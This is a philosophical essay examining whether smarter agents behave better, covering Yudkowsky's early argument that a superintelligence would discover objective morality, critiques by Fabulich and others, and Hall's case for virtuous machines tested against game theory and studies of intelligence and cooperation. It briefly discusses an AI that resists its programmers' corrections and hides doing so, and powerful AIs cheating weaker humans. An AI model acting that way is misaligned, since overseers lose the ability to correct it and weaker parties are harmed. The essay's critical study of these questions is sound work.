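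That answer fits adults who edit their own genes better than it fits parents who choose among embryos, since the child has no say. It also leaves out the pressure that many separate choices can create. Pearce asks what parent would want "a low-status depressive 'loser'", and he expects parents' preferences to act as a new selection pressure on humanity. Such choices could express contempt for people who are depressed or poor even if no official ordered them. Persson and Savulescu reject mass genetic screening and selection as morally unacceptable, but they want to make moral enhancement compulsory, so somebody would have to decide for everyone else what a good character is.

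Sparrow considers that decision elitist and also sees a practical problem. If people are too flawed to handle their present technology, they may be too flawed to handle a technology for changing motives, which a dictator could use to make a population docile. Making people obedient would also probably be easier than making them good. Sparrow would want strong democratic institutions, international regulation, and citizens educated enough to resist demagogues before trusting a government with such power. He suspects that a society with these safeguards could deal with climate change and weapons of mass destruction without using drugs to change people's motives.

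## The early argument that a superintelligence would find out what is right

Anyone trying to improve minds has to decide what counts as better, and Sparrow feared that people might be too flawed to decide well. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky thought people could leave the decision to a superintelligence. He also thought he could prove that building one was right without knowing what rightness was or whether anything was right.

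His messages and web pages from 1997 to 2002 record how he made this argument and slowly gave it up. About a decade after he began making it, he retold the story in essays that call his younger selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000". In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences, he warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the argument and finds his old writings too painful to reread. His later account matches the early documents in outline, but not on every important point.

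### Value without anyone to value it

In February 1997, Yudkowsky argued with John K. Clark, another member of the Extropians list, about whether a thing can simply have value *to* somebody. Yudkowsky called that idea an evasion, because either things have value or everything is valueless. He wrote that someone could program a computer to print "Cats have value to me" and nothing important would have happened. If value were merely whatever an agent acts to maximise, he argued, a thermostat's meaning of life would be a temperature of 74 degrees.

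Two days later, Yudkowsky sent Clark a deliberately crude sketch of a program in which goals get their value from other goals. Dressing properly, for example, helps with reproduction, which is worth 400, and helps to avoid embarrassment, which is worth −300. Each connection has a weight, so the value of dressing properly is

400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350

The program can explain the 350 but not the 400 or the −300, which the programmer typed in. Evolution supplied the equivalent numbers in people, and Yudkowsky did not want them to govern him. He wrote that maximising intrinsic value was "the only logical basis for a goal system", and that he tried to follow the goals he could justify even when he wanted something else.

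Yudkowsky did not know what had intrinsic value, but his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) offered a general audience a provisional answer: "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He wrote that people then alive might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those were. The page, which he updated in 2000, also addressed the more practical question of why anyone should get up in the morning.

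### The argument as a sum

Yudkowsky used a calculation to justify creating successors without knowing what is valuable. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals have zero value and then stop acting. This possibility did not worry him, because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

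To see why it cancels, let *p* be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let V(A) be the value of an action A if they are. If nothing has value, every action is worth 0. The expected utility of A, meaning its average value weighted by probability, is then

EU(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.2, that building a superintelligence is worth 100 if anything has value, and that not building one is worth 0. Building then has an expected utility of

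0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

Not building has an expected utility of 0, while building would have an expected utility of 1 even if *p* were only 0.01. As long as there is some chance that life has meaning, the size of that chance doesn't affect the choice.

As Yudkowsky later reconstructed it, the whole argument was:

1. If nothing matters, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that case.
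2. If something does matter, the problem of what it is has probably proved too hard for humans, who are still arguing about it. A superintelligence could solve it.
3. Other technologies may destroy humanity first, so we should build a superintelligence quickly.

He had an answer for anyone who warned that the superintelligence would kill everybody. He argued that such a person must mean either that killing everybody is right, which there was no reason to believe, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

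The second step requires the superintelligence to act on what it discovers. Yudkowsky argued in *Singularity Analysis* that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive better than lies when a mind keeps redesigning itself. He argued that an imposed goal would be lost at some stage and never return, while the mind could always work out a logical goal again. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate. He gave an 85% chance that logical goals become certain to win above some level of intelligence.

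The comparison with truth is weaker than it looks. A mind loses a false belief because the belief makes wrong predictions. Liking chocolate makes no predictions, so a mind could correct all its factual errors and still like chocolate.

### Goals from a blank slate

In February 1999, Yudkowsky told Bostrom that an AI could reason its way to goals even if its programmers gave it none, and that he had a "specific formal result" to prove it. Bostrom answered, "What?!?" Yudkowsky then set out the reasoning:

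1. The AI considers two possibilities. Either some goal has a value other than zero, or all goals have a value of zero. It does not know how likely each is.
2. If all goals have a value of zero, its choices are all equally good, so that possibility cannot affect what it does.
3. The AI can therefore always act as if there is a goal G that has value, although it doesn't know what G is.
4. Thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, so the AI now has something to do, which is to think about G.

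He called such goals "interim" goals because the AI would hold them only until it discovered the real one. If its programmers had also told it to make humans happy, it would work out its own value for that goal, which would be "probably but not necessarily positive".

A commenter on *Real meaning of life has been found*, a LessWrong post by someone who still accepts the FAQ's answer, asks why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation. This is a good objection, because the AI can get to the third step only if it already tends to choose options that might have value over options that can't. A programmer has to put that tendency in, just as one has to type in the 400 for reproduction.

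In the same exchange, Bostrom had suggested a compromise in which programmers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and let them revise it once they were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. He said that if an objective morality existed, the superintelligences would discover it and change their values anyway. Yudkowsky said he could accept this as an outcome of the debate, but worried that an AI might go insane if its imposed goals conflicted with the ones it worked out for itself.

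Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained his preference by comparing two imaginary machines. Bostrom's has the fixed goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's has only interim goals. Both make almost the same choices at first. When they redesign themselves, however, Bostrom's machine may discard its fixed goal as a leftover from bad programming, whereas Yudkowsky's can derive its goals again. Yudkowsky had realised that day that such an AI did not need a separate goal system, so his published design was already out of date.

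### Fabulich's third case

That March, Dan Fabulich pointed out another gap in the sum. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected that Yudkowsky had considered only two possibilities, that a goal has objective value or that it has no value at all. A goal might instead have value only to the agent who holds it.

Fabulich imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may give this result a positive value while Fabulich gives it a negative one, and if value is relative to the agent, both are correct. He would then be right not to help build such an AI.

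Fabulich's case does not cancel. If we keep the invented numbers but suppose that the remaining 0.8 belongs to his case, and that the AI would destroy everything the person deciding cares about, the sum becomes

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100) = −60

The probability of objective value hasn't changed, but the result has gone from 20 to −60. Other ways of dividing the remaining 0.8 give results in between:

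| Objective value (+100) | No value (0) | Value only to the agent (−100) | Result of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −60 |

Yudkowsky was right that the case in which nothing matters can be ignored. But if the possible gains and losses are equal in size, building a superintelligence is worse than not building one whenever Fabulich's case is more likely than the case in which objective value exists.

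Using these numbers requires measuring objective value and one person's own values on the same scale, and it isn't clear how anyone could do that. But Fabulich doesn't need a precise scale, because in the case he describes some choices are better than others for the person choosing. That person therefore can't treat the choice as making no difference.

Yudkowsky answered the same day. He said the AI would assume that one of its options was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. He had separated his goal system from the idea of objective morality. This may explain how the AI could make choices if value is subjective, but Fabulich had asked whether *he* should support building it, and the option most correct to the AI might still be to use him for spare parts.

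### The case for haste

Yudkowsky also had a practical argument that did not depend on the meaning of life. In a message that December, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he wanted to build a self-improving AI mainly to get ahead of nanotechnology, which might produce "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. Apart from himself, he could name only two people he might trust more than an AI, and he added that he would trust an AI over any of them.

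The day after Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich, the list was discussing another of his estimates, that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI and expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015. He therefore could not be choosy about what kind of superintelligence came first. A list member who signed himself den Otter replied that any superintelligence other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, because humans could not predict what it would do. He proposed escaping to Mars. He also said, in ruder words, that he would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

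One could in principle use the practical argument to answer Fabulich without appealing to objective value. Suppose someone values his life at 100, has a 90% chance of dying in a war if nobody builds the AI, and has a 50% chance of being killed by the AI if somebody does. His expected loss is 90 without the AI and 50 with it, so he should want it built. If the chance of war is only 20%, his expected loss without the AI is 20, and he should oppose it. His choice depends on the two risks, and Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk of war was poor, since the war he expected before 2015 never came.

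Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in a discussion with den Otter in March 2000, arguing that the right action was the same for a selfish person, an altruist and someone who served objective morality. Den Otter hoped to copy his own mind into a computer and become the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave this plan about a 0.1% chance of success, because many people would be competing for one place, and gave an AI that would protect everyone a 30% chance. When den Otter asked where the 30% came from, Yudkowsky said he had made it up, but that he would defend a range from 10% to 70%.

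The later essays make him sound more naive about these risks than he was. In Read the Sequences' *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he remembers assuming until about 2001 that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. But in *Singularity Analysis* he had already written that the ultimate good might require breaking up humanity for spare atoms, and in March 2000 he told den Otter, whose reply quotes him, that there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out". He thought people would have to face the danger sooner or later, and that waiting exposed them to other dangers as well.

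Few others on the list were reassured. Another member summarised Yudkowsky as believing that if a moral superintelligence wiped people out, it would be right to do so, and said he had never heard of anyone else who found this comforting. He added that most members considered absolute morality incoherent.

### A backup morality

In the same month, Yudkowsky still believed that above some level of intelligence, higher than any human's, "it becomes possible to see the objectively correct moral decisions". But he was already planning to give the AI "suggestions" that would provide the happiest outcome for humanity if the AI failed to discover any motives of its own.

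Yudkowsky's later account of that year, *That Tiny Note of Discord* in Read the Sequences, begins with the thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. He first answered that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project and support another one, and the conflict could delay the right outcome if life did have meaning. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to fund something he would regret, so he began to consider how to write a "backup" morality into an AI.

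He remembers this as a small worry that occurred to him in 2000. Fabulich had written to him with much the same worry a year earlier, and Bostrom had proposed a similar remedy the month before that. The delay suggests that a good objection was not enough to change his mind while he still thought he had a proof.

By September 2000, Yudkowsky had changed the plan. He told the list that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He called this a split-case scenario, with one part for objective morality and one for subjective morality. The second case no longer counted as zero in the sum. He also decided to write a web page about Friendly AI.

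When Yudkowsky thought about the backup, he soon ran into engineering problems that he could skip under the earlier argument. He put some of them to the list two weeks later in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2000). An AI whose highest goal is friendliness will spend nearly all its time on tasks such as chess or rewriting code, where friendliness makes no difference, and he asked whether its later versions might come to put those tasks first. He also asked how programmers who make a mistake in the goals can correct an AI that has a reason to prevent the correction, and perhaps to hide that it is doing so.

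The planned web page became the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Yudkowsky later recalled that he first thought of it as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. Having one made it easier to doubt his original plan, because he could admit a 10% chance of being wrong, and then a 20% chance, without giving up the project.

Yudkowsky's messages from 2002 show how far his views had shifted. In January, he called the FAQ "a bit obsolete". Four days later, he wrote that people would have to understand how evolution had accidentally produced creatures who ask about the meaning of life before they could answer the question. He did not rule out that it had an answer. By June, he treated objective morality as only one of several possibilities that a Friendly AI should be able to handle. Three years earlier, he had said that he was in no position to be choosy,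 but he now thought any permanent compromise of humanity's potential was unacceptable. He wrote, "If you can't build something eternal and optimal, don't build something eternal."

According to his later account, he still thought in 2002 that the 1997 plan might have worked, and he did not give it up completely until later. He regrets changing his mind so gradually, because no single step felt like a disaster and so he never stopped to reconsider the rest of his strategy. In 2001 he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. His views eventually changed so much that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an article about a recent debate between him and other veterans of the list, introduces him as a former evangelist for superintelligence.

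### The errors he later named

Looking back, Yudkowsky thought the argument had more flaws than he could count, but he singled out two. One was that he had treated utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain in absolute amounts, so that a meaningless life contained none. The number 0 has no special role in the calculation. If every outcome were worth 100, that case would drop out as well:

EU(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 100

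The added amount is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one is best. Only differences between outcomes matter, and in decision theory these represent an agent's preferences. "All outcomes have equal utility" therefore describes an agent who doesn't care what happens. Atkins cared whether he lived, and he would have gone on caring even if a philosopher had proved that the universe had no purpose. So the case Yudkowsky cancelled was one that Atkins, like almost everyone else, could not be in.

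The other error was to assume that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. An argument might drive every possible mind to cover the Earth in concrete without making this right. And torturing someone for fun may be wrong even if some mind could understand every reason against it and remain unmoved.

There may also be no argument that compels every mind. In a later essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky points out that for any machine that accepts an argument, somebody could build a nearly identical one with a device that makes it reject the argument. He concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

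This second error damages the sum even if Fabulich was wrong and value is entirely objective. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly discover what is right, but there is only an even chance that it would act on the discovery, and otherwise it would destroy everything of value. In the objective case, building is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

The argument meant to justify building a superintelligence now gives no reason for or against doing so. If the chance that the superintelligence acts rightly is any lower, the result is negative.

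Yudkowsky also blamed his confidence that he could reason about something he found completely mysterious for the error. He had linked morality to consciousness because pleasure seemed one of the best candidates for an intrinsic good. He had also guessed that consciousness required new physics that only a superintelligence could understand. Once he had proved that the possibility of a meaningless life could be ignored, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely.

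### Whether the view falls with the argument

The calculation was an argument about what to do. It could not show that a superintelligence would find out what is right, because its second step assumed this. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can therefore reject the calculation and still expect a more intelligent mind to know more about morality. The most fervent advocate of that expectation abandoned it, but this does not count much against it, since he had been confident in 1997 as well. The reasons he gave for changing his mind are better evidence.

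Those reasons mostly concern motivation. If they hold, a superintelligence might understand morality better than people do and still not care about it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates ability from goals in the same way.

Part of the old argument is also still useful as advice for people who are unsure what matters. The LessWrong commenter noticed that for nearly any goal, it helps to get better at finding out what the goal is. Someone who doesn't yet know what is valuable therefore has a reason to protect anyone who might find out, and to avoid irreversible steps. In 1997, Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, but it is at least as good a reason not to let an untested superintelligence replace everyone else working on the question.

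## Whether smarter agents cooperate more and behave better

Yudkowsky's early argument relied on an objective morality that a superintelligence could discover. Self-interest is another reason to expect smarter agents to behave well. If lying and stealing are bad policies in the long run, an agent that looks further ahead should do less of both, even if nothing is objectively wrong.

J. Storrs Hall gives the fullest transhumanist version of this argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He thinks people have become better mostly because they have become smarter, and that AIs stand "a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are". He considers it almost certain that someone will build a superhuman psychopath. But he expects about ten years to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people,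 which he thinks would prevent any single group from controlling the outcome and give well-behaved AIs time to form a community.

### Why Hall expects virtuous machines

Hall's main reason for expecting smarter agents to behave better is that they can see further ahead. Hall explains in *Ethics for Machines* that early chess programs might take a pawn with the queen because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen on the next move. A cheat makes the same kind of mistake when he takes an immediate gain without foreseeing that people who know what he did will refuse to deal with him. A more intelligent agent is more likely to foresee this. An AI might also live indefinitely, in which case it could benefit from a good reputation for longer and could not count on dying before anyone discovered its crimes.

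Hall takes World Bank figures from 2006 as a sign that honest societies prosper. Natural resources made up 26% of total wealth in low-income countries but only 2% in high-income ones, where about 80% was intangible, meaning people's skills and institutions such as the rule of law. But rich countries can also afford better schools and courts, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the wealth came from honesty.

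Hall also relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. A program called "tit for tat", which began by cooperating and then copied its partner's last move, did well by cooperating with other "nice" programs. Hall expects AIs to keep track of far more partners than people can, which would help honest AIs find each other.

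Hall's other reasons concern human weaknesses that machines might lack. AIs need not feel sexual jealousy, or the anger that makes a poker player bet wildly after a bad hand. They also need not defer to status as people do. Hall blames this deference for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. AIs might also understand their own motives better than people, who Hall says deceive themselves because the easiest way to lie convincingly is to believe the lie.

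Most of these advantages would come from a machine's design rather than its intelligence. Engineers could build a machine with or without anger, however intelligent it was. Hall himself expects companies to build AIs that are aggressive, opportunistic and selfish. Of the advantages he lists, only foresight, skill at judging partners and an understanding of ethics should grow with intelligence.

Over the last forty thousand years, he says, people went from small tribes in almost constant war to largely peaceful societies that span continents. The genes behind their moral sense hardly changed in that time, so he credits better ideas. But then people became smarter only in the sense that they inherited more knowledge and better institutions, and their brains may have been no more capable than before. A machine would benefit in the same way only if it took in the right ideas and had a reason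 to act on them.

### When honesty pays

The prisoner's dilemma makes the argument from foresight precise. Two traders exchange goods, and each can deal honestly or cheat. Each gets R if both are honest and P if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets T, and the partner gets S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so in a single exchange each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

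Now suppose the traders meet again and again, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Let δ be the weight a trader puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the trader is impatient, or if the partnership may end. The two policies are then worth:

Honest: R + δR + δ²R + ... = R/(1 − δ)

Cheating: T + δP + δ²P + ... = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

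δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A trader who weights the next round at 0.8 gets 15 from honesty and 9 from cheating. One who weights it at 0.3 gets about 4.3 from honesty and 5.4 from cheating. Greater foresight can therefore lead a trader to stop cheating even if he has become no kinder.

Even when the formula shows that honesty can last, it may never begin. If both traders already cheat, neither gains by becoming the only honest one, however patient they are. Each first needs some reason to expect the other to be honest.

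Agents also need to believe each other's threats, and anger helps with that. Chasing a thief across the country may cost more than he stole, so a calm victim would let him go, and a thief who knew this would have little to fear. Hall accepts that the desire for revenge evolved for this purpose but thinks a police force works better. AIs might do better still by letting others inspect their programs to check that they would keep a promise. That could make honesty possible even between strangers who will never meet again. However, the stranger would have to understand the program and be sure the AI was really running it.

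### When one side is much stronger

Hall warns that abilities may differ far more among AIs than among people, and that an early lead may help an AI acquire resources. This, he writes, could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. The formula shows how. Suppose one trader is so strong that the weaker one can hardly hurt it, and it gets 2.9 per round after the partnership breaks down. The threshold for the stronger trader becomes

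(5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9) = 2/2.1 ≈ 0.95

At a weight of 0.8, honesty is still worth 15 to the stronger trader, but cheating is now worth 16.6. Other values of P give these thresholds:

| Stronger side's payoff after a breakdown (P) | Weight on the future needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 |

A very patient AI might still be honest when P is 2.9. When P reaches 3, the AI loses nothing by ending the partnership, so any agent that values the present even slightly more than the future will cheat. More foresight can't help, because a far-sighted agent would see that it had nothing to lose.

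Other strong agents could protect the weak by refusing to deal with anyone who cheated them. People do this for each other through courts and boycotts, and Hall hopes for societies of honest AIs. But those AIs would need a reason to care how weak partners are treated. They might reasonably conclude that an AI that cheats humans is still safe for other AIs to trade with, because other AIs can punish it.

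Hall's answer to the gap in ability is trade, which can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You now have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

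The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but taking his workshop may be better still. The trade gains you half an hour's work a day, or four widgets. If you were a program that could run a second copy of itself in Joe's workshop, the copy would make 64 widgets a day. Hall himself accepts the premise of this objection, that two agents with different goals will each prefer to use a resource for their own purposes.

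### Intelligence and violent crime

Hall also appeals to human evidence, saying that criminality is strongly and negatively correlated with IQ. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, tested this on 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test when the army called them up at about 18. The researchers linked the scores to convictions for violent crime up to 2009.

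On the test's nine-point scale, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8, a gap of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The statistical model's coefficient was −0.19 per point. This means that if a man had a 6.6% chance of a violent conviction, the average in the full-brother sample, a similar man who scored one standard deviation higher would have about a 3% chance.

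Poverty or bad parenting might cause both low scores and violence. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town barely changed the coefficient, but these measures miss a great deal about a childhood, so Frisell and colleagues compared brothers. The higher-scoring brother was still less likely to have a conviction, which means family background doesn't explain the whole association. But the coefficient shrank to −0.10, which would lower the 6.6% chance to about 4.4% instead of 3%. Errors in the test exaggerate this kind of shrinkage but probably don't account for all of it, so part of the association seems to come from what brothers share.

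The rest may or may not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers can also differ in impulsiveness, which may lead a boy both to do badly on tests and to get into fights. Cleverer offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. The study covered crimes such as assault, robbery and threats, but not fraud, where intelligence might help the criminal.

### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

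Laboratory games let researchers observe cheating directly. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collected experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average SAT score. Jones thinks that people with high IQs tend to be more patient and better at working out what game they are in. However, the study compares schools, and schools with high scores differ from others in many ways.

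Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) ran a tighter test in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave students a reasoning test and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how they were sorted. Each student then played the game with a series of anonymous partners. After every round, the pair had a three-in-four chance of playing together again.

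Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher-scoring group rose to between 80% and 90%, while the other stayed at about 40%. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to players in the lower-scoring group who defected just after both partners had cooperated. They compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule and can repeat it but fail to apply it. In a game where nobody could gain by breaking off cooperation, the two groups did equally well. The difference appeared where players had to give up a quick gain for a later one, which makes it more likely that ability itself mattered.

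When the chance of another round was only one in two, the clear difference disappeared, and cooperation was low in most sessions of both groups. Mutual cooperation paid 48, mutual defection 25, and defecting against a cooperator 50, so the threshold from the formula was

(50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08

Lasting cooperation was therefore possible in both versions, but the risk of trusting someone first differed. A player who cooperated while their partner defected got only 12. If some partners always defect and the rest cooperate until betrayed, a player does better by starting as a cooperator when at least 16% of partners are cooperative, given a three-in-four chance of another round. With a one-in-two chance, the threshold rises to 38%.

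When asked about their motives, the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The higher scorers seem to have been better at pursuing their own long-term interest, but no more concerned about their partners than the other students were.

In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes the opposite suspicion, that intelligence helps defectors more than cooperators because defection takes trickery. He answers with Jones's results, but those come from repeated games, where a player who tricks others soon loses something as a result.

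### When cheating is safe

Players in a single anonymous game have no prudential reason to cooperate. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the result in its title and attributes it to intelligent people more easily grasping that nobody will know what they did. Jones expects this same perceptiveness to make people cooperate.

Other evidence from one-shot games is more favorable to Hall's view. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and others in which one person sends money to another, who can send some back. People with higher IQ scores sent more. When they received money, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. Returning money in a game that is about to end brings no material benefit, so prudence can't easily explain it. The higher scorers may have valued fairness, or followed habits that serve them well in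 ordinary life, where most dealings are repeated.

Knowing that a partner is less able can also weaken cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and showed some pairs how their reasoning scores compared. This reduced the higher-scoring partner's odds of cooperating in the first round by almost 80%, or roughly 12 percentage points. The lower-scoring partner earned about 2.3 units less in that round, while the higher scorer's earnings hardly changed.

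The partners in this experiment had equal power, since each could punish the other equally hard. Believing that the other person might not understand the game was enough to reduce trust. Lambrecht and colleagues found something similar in a game where both partners want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The higher scorers insisted on their own preference more often when they saw the scores, unless the other person stood to lose a lot by giving in. The researchers suspect that people with more to lose were less willing to give in, and that this discouraged others from trying to force them. If they are right, the weaker side's resistance protected it, but Hall's unequal AIs might no longer have to fear such resistance.

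Hall mentions another experiment about being watched, in which psychologists at Newcastle University put a picture above the price list for their department's coffee honesty box. They collected nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. Hall concludes that crude cues switch human honesty on and off.

Later work gives this only partial support. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) combined many experiments and found no overall effect on how much people gave. *Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found that images of eyes reduced bad behaviour by about a third. Not paying for coffee is closer to bad behaviour than to a lack of generosity, so the original result may be real, but a threefold effect from one office kitchen is probably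 exaggerated. Even if the result is accurate, it does little to support Hall's argument. The eyes made people honest by confusing them about whether anyone was watching, and a smarter person would see that it was only a picture and might not pay.

### Rising test scores and declining violence

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because people reason better. He links the recent part of the decline to the rise in IQ scores that Hanson mentioned. The gains are largest on abstract puzzles, and Pinker thinks that people used to abstraction find it easier to step outside their own point of view. If I want you to take my interests seriously, I can't argue that they count for more merely because they are mine. Someone who applies this consistently will find it hard to defend slavery or cruelty to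 foreigners. Pinker calls the possible result a moral Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who drew attention to the rise in scores.

Pinker's argument assumes reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it. An agent that needs nothing from others has no need to persuade them, so it can accept the logic and still ignore their interests. His mechanism therefore has some of the same weakness as Hall's trade, although people who have formed the habit of impartial reasoning may apply it to the powerless too.

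The timing is awkward for the argument that better reasoning reduced violence. Homicide in western Europe had fallen enormously before anyone measured the rise in test scores, and violent crime in the United States increased sharply from the 1960s while scores kept rising. Pinker also credits stronger states, trade and cultural change, which makes it difficult to tell how much better reasoning contributed.

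Critics have also questioned both trends. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. That affects Pinker's claim about great wars more than his claims about murder or torture. If IQ scores rose three points a decade for a century, the average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70 by today's standards, a level now associated with intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes the average person was that impaired, so people have probably improved at the kind of thinking the tests measure without becoming that much more intelligent in general.

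### Whether understanding ethics improves conduct

Hall expects AIs to absorb everything people have written on moral philosophy and understand it better than people do. The nearest human equivalent is a professor of ethics. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments in the United States. They asked about things like voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against direct evidence. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

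The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest on eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. Meat was an exception, since ethicists disapproved of it more and reported eating less of it.

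Neither survey provides much evidence about intelligence, because the comparison groups were professors too. The surveys also can't show how the ethics professors would have behaved without studying ethics. People who find it difficult to behave well may be drawn to the subject, and years of study may have raised them to the average. The surveys do show that a person can know a great deal about ethics, and publish arguments about it, without behaving noticeably differently from colleagues.

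Self-knowledge is not closely tied to intelligence either. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described common thinking errors to volunteers and asked how prone they and other people were to making them. Most rated other people as more biased than themselves. More intelligent volunteers showed this blind spot at least as strongly, and those who considered themselves less biased were generally no better at avoiding the errors. A machine might know itself better if it could read a reliable record of its own workings, but that self-knowledge would come from the record, not from its intelligence.

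The best evidence that moral reasoning can change conduct comes from an experiment reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). The researchers assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a video and spent fifty minutes discussing the topic. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charitable giving.

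Because the researchers chose what each student studied, the lesson probably caused the change. Self-interest is also a less likely explanation than in the cooperation games, since cows can't retaliate or refuse to trade. But the researchers could not tell which part of the lesson worked. Students may have followed the argument, been upset by the video or wanted to fit in with their discussion group. The researchers also did not compare more and less intelligent students, so the result does not show whether smarter students respond more.

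## Whether reasoning can give an agent better goals

The students who bought less meat after a philosophy class probably disliked cruelty before they enrolled. The lesson may only have shown them that something they already cared about had a bearing on lunch. Some philosophers think reasoning can do much more, and can lead an agent to good goals whatever it wanted at the start. Their argument needs three premises:

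1. *Realism.* There are moral truths.
2. *Discovery.* An agent that reasons well enough will find them.
3. *Motivation.* An agent that has found them will act on them.

The motivation premise is stronger than motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right always motivates a person, at least somewhat, to do it. A man who finds a wallet full of cash may sincerely judge that he ought to return it, feel a twinge of guilt and keep the money. This is consistent with internalism, because his guilt counts as some motivation to return it. Intelligence can guarantee good conduct only if the agent's moral judgement outweighs everything else the agent wants.

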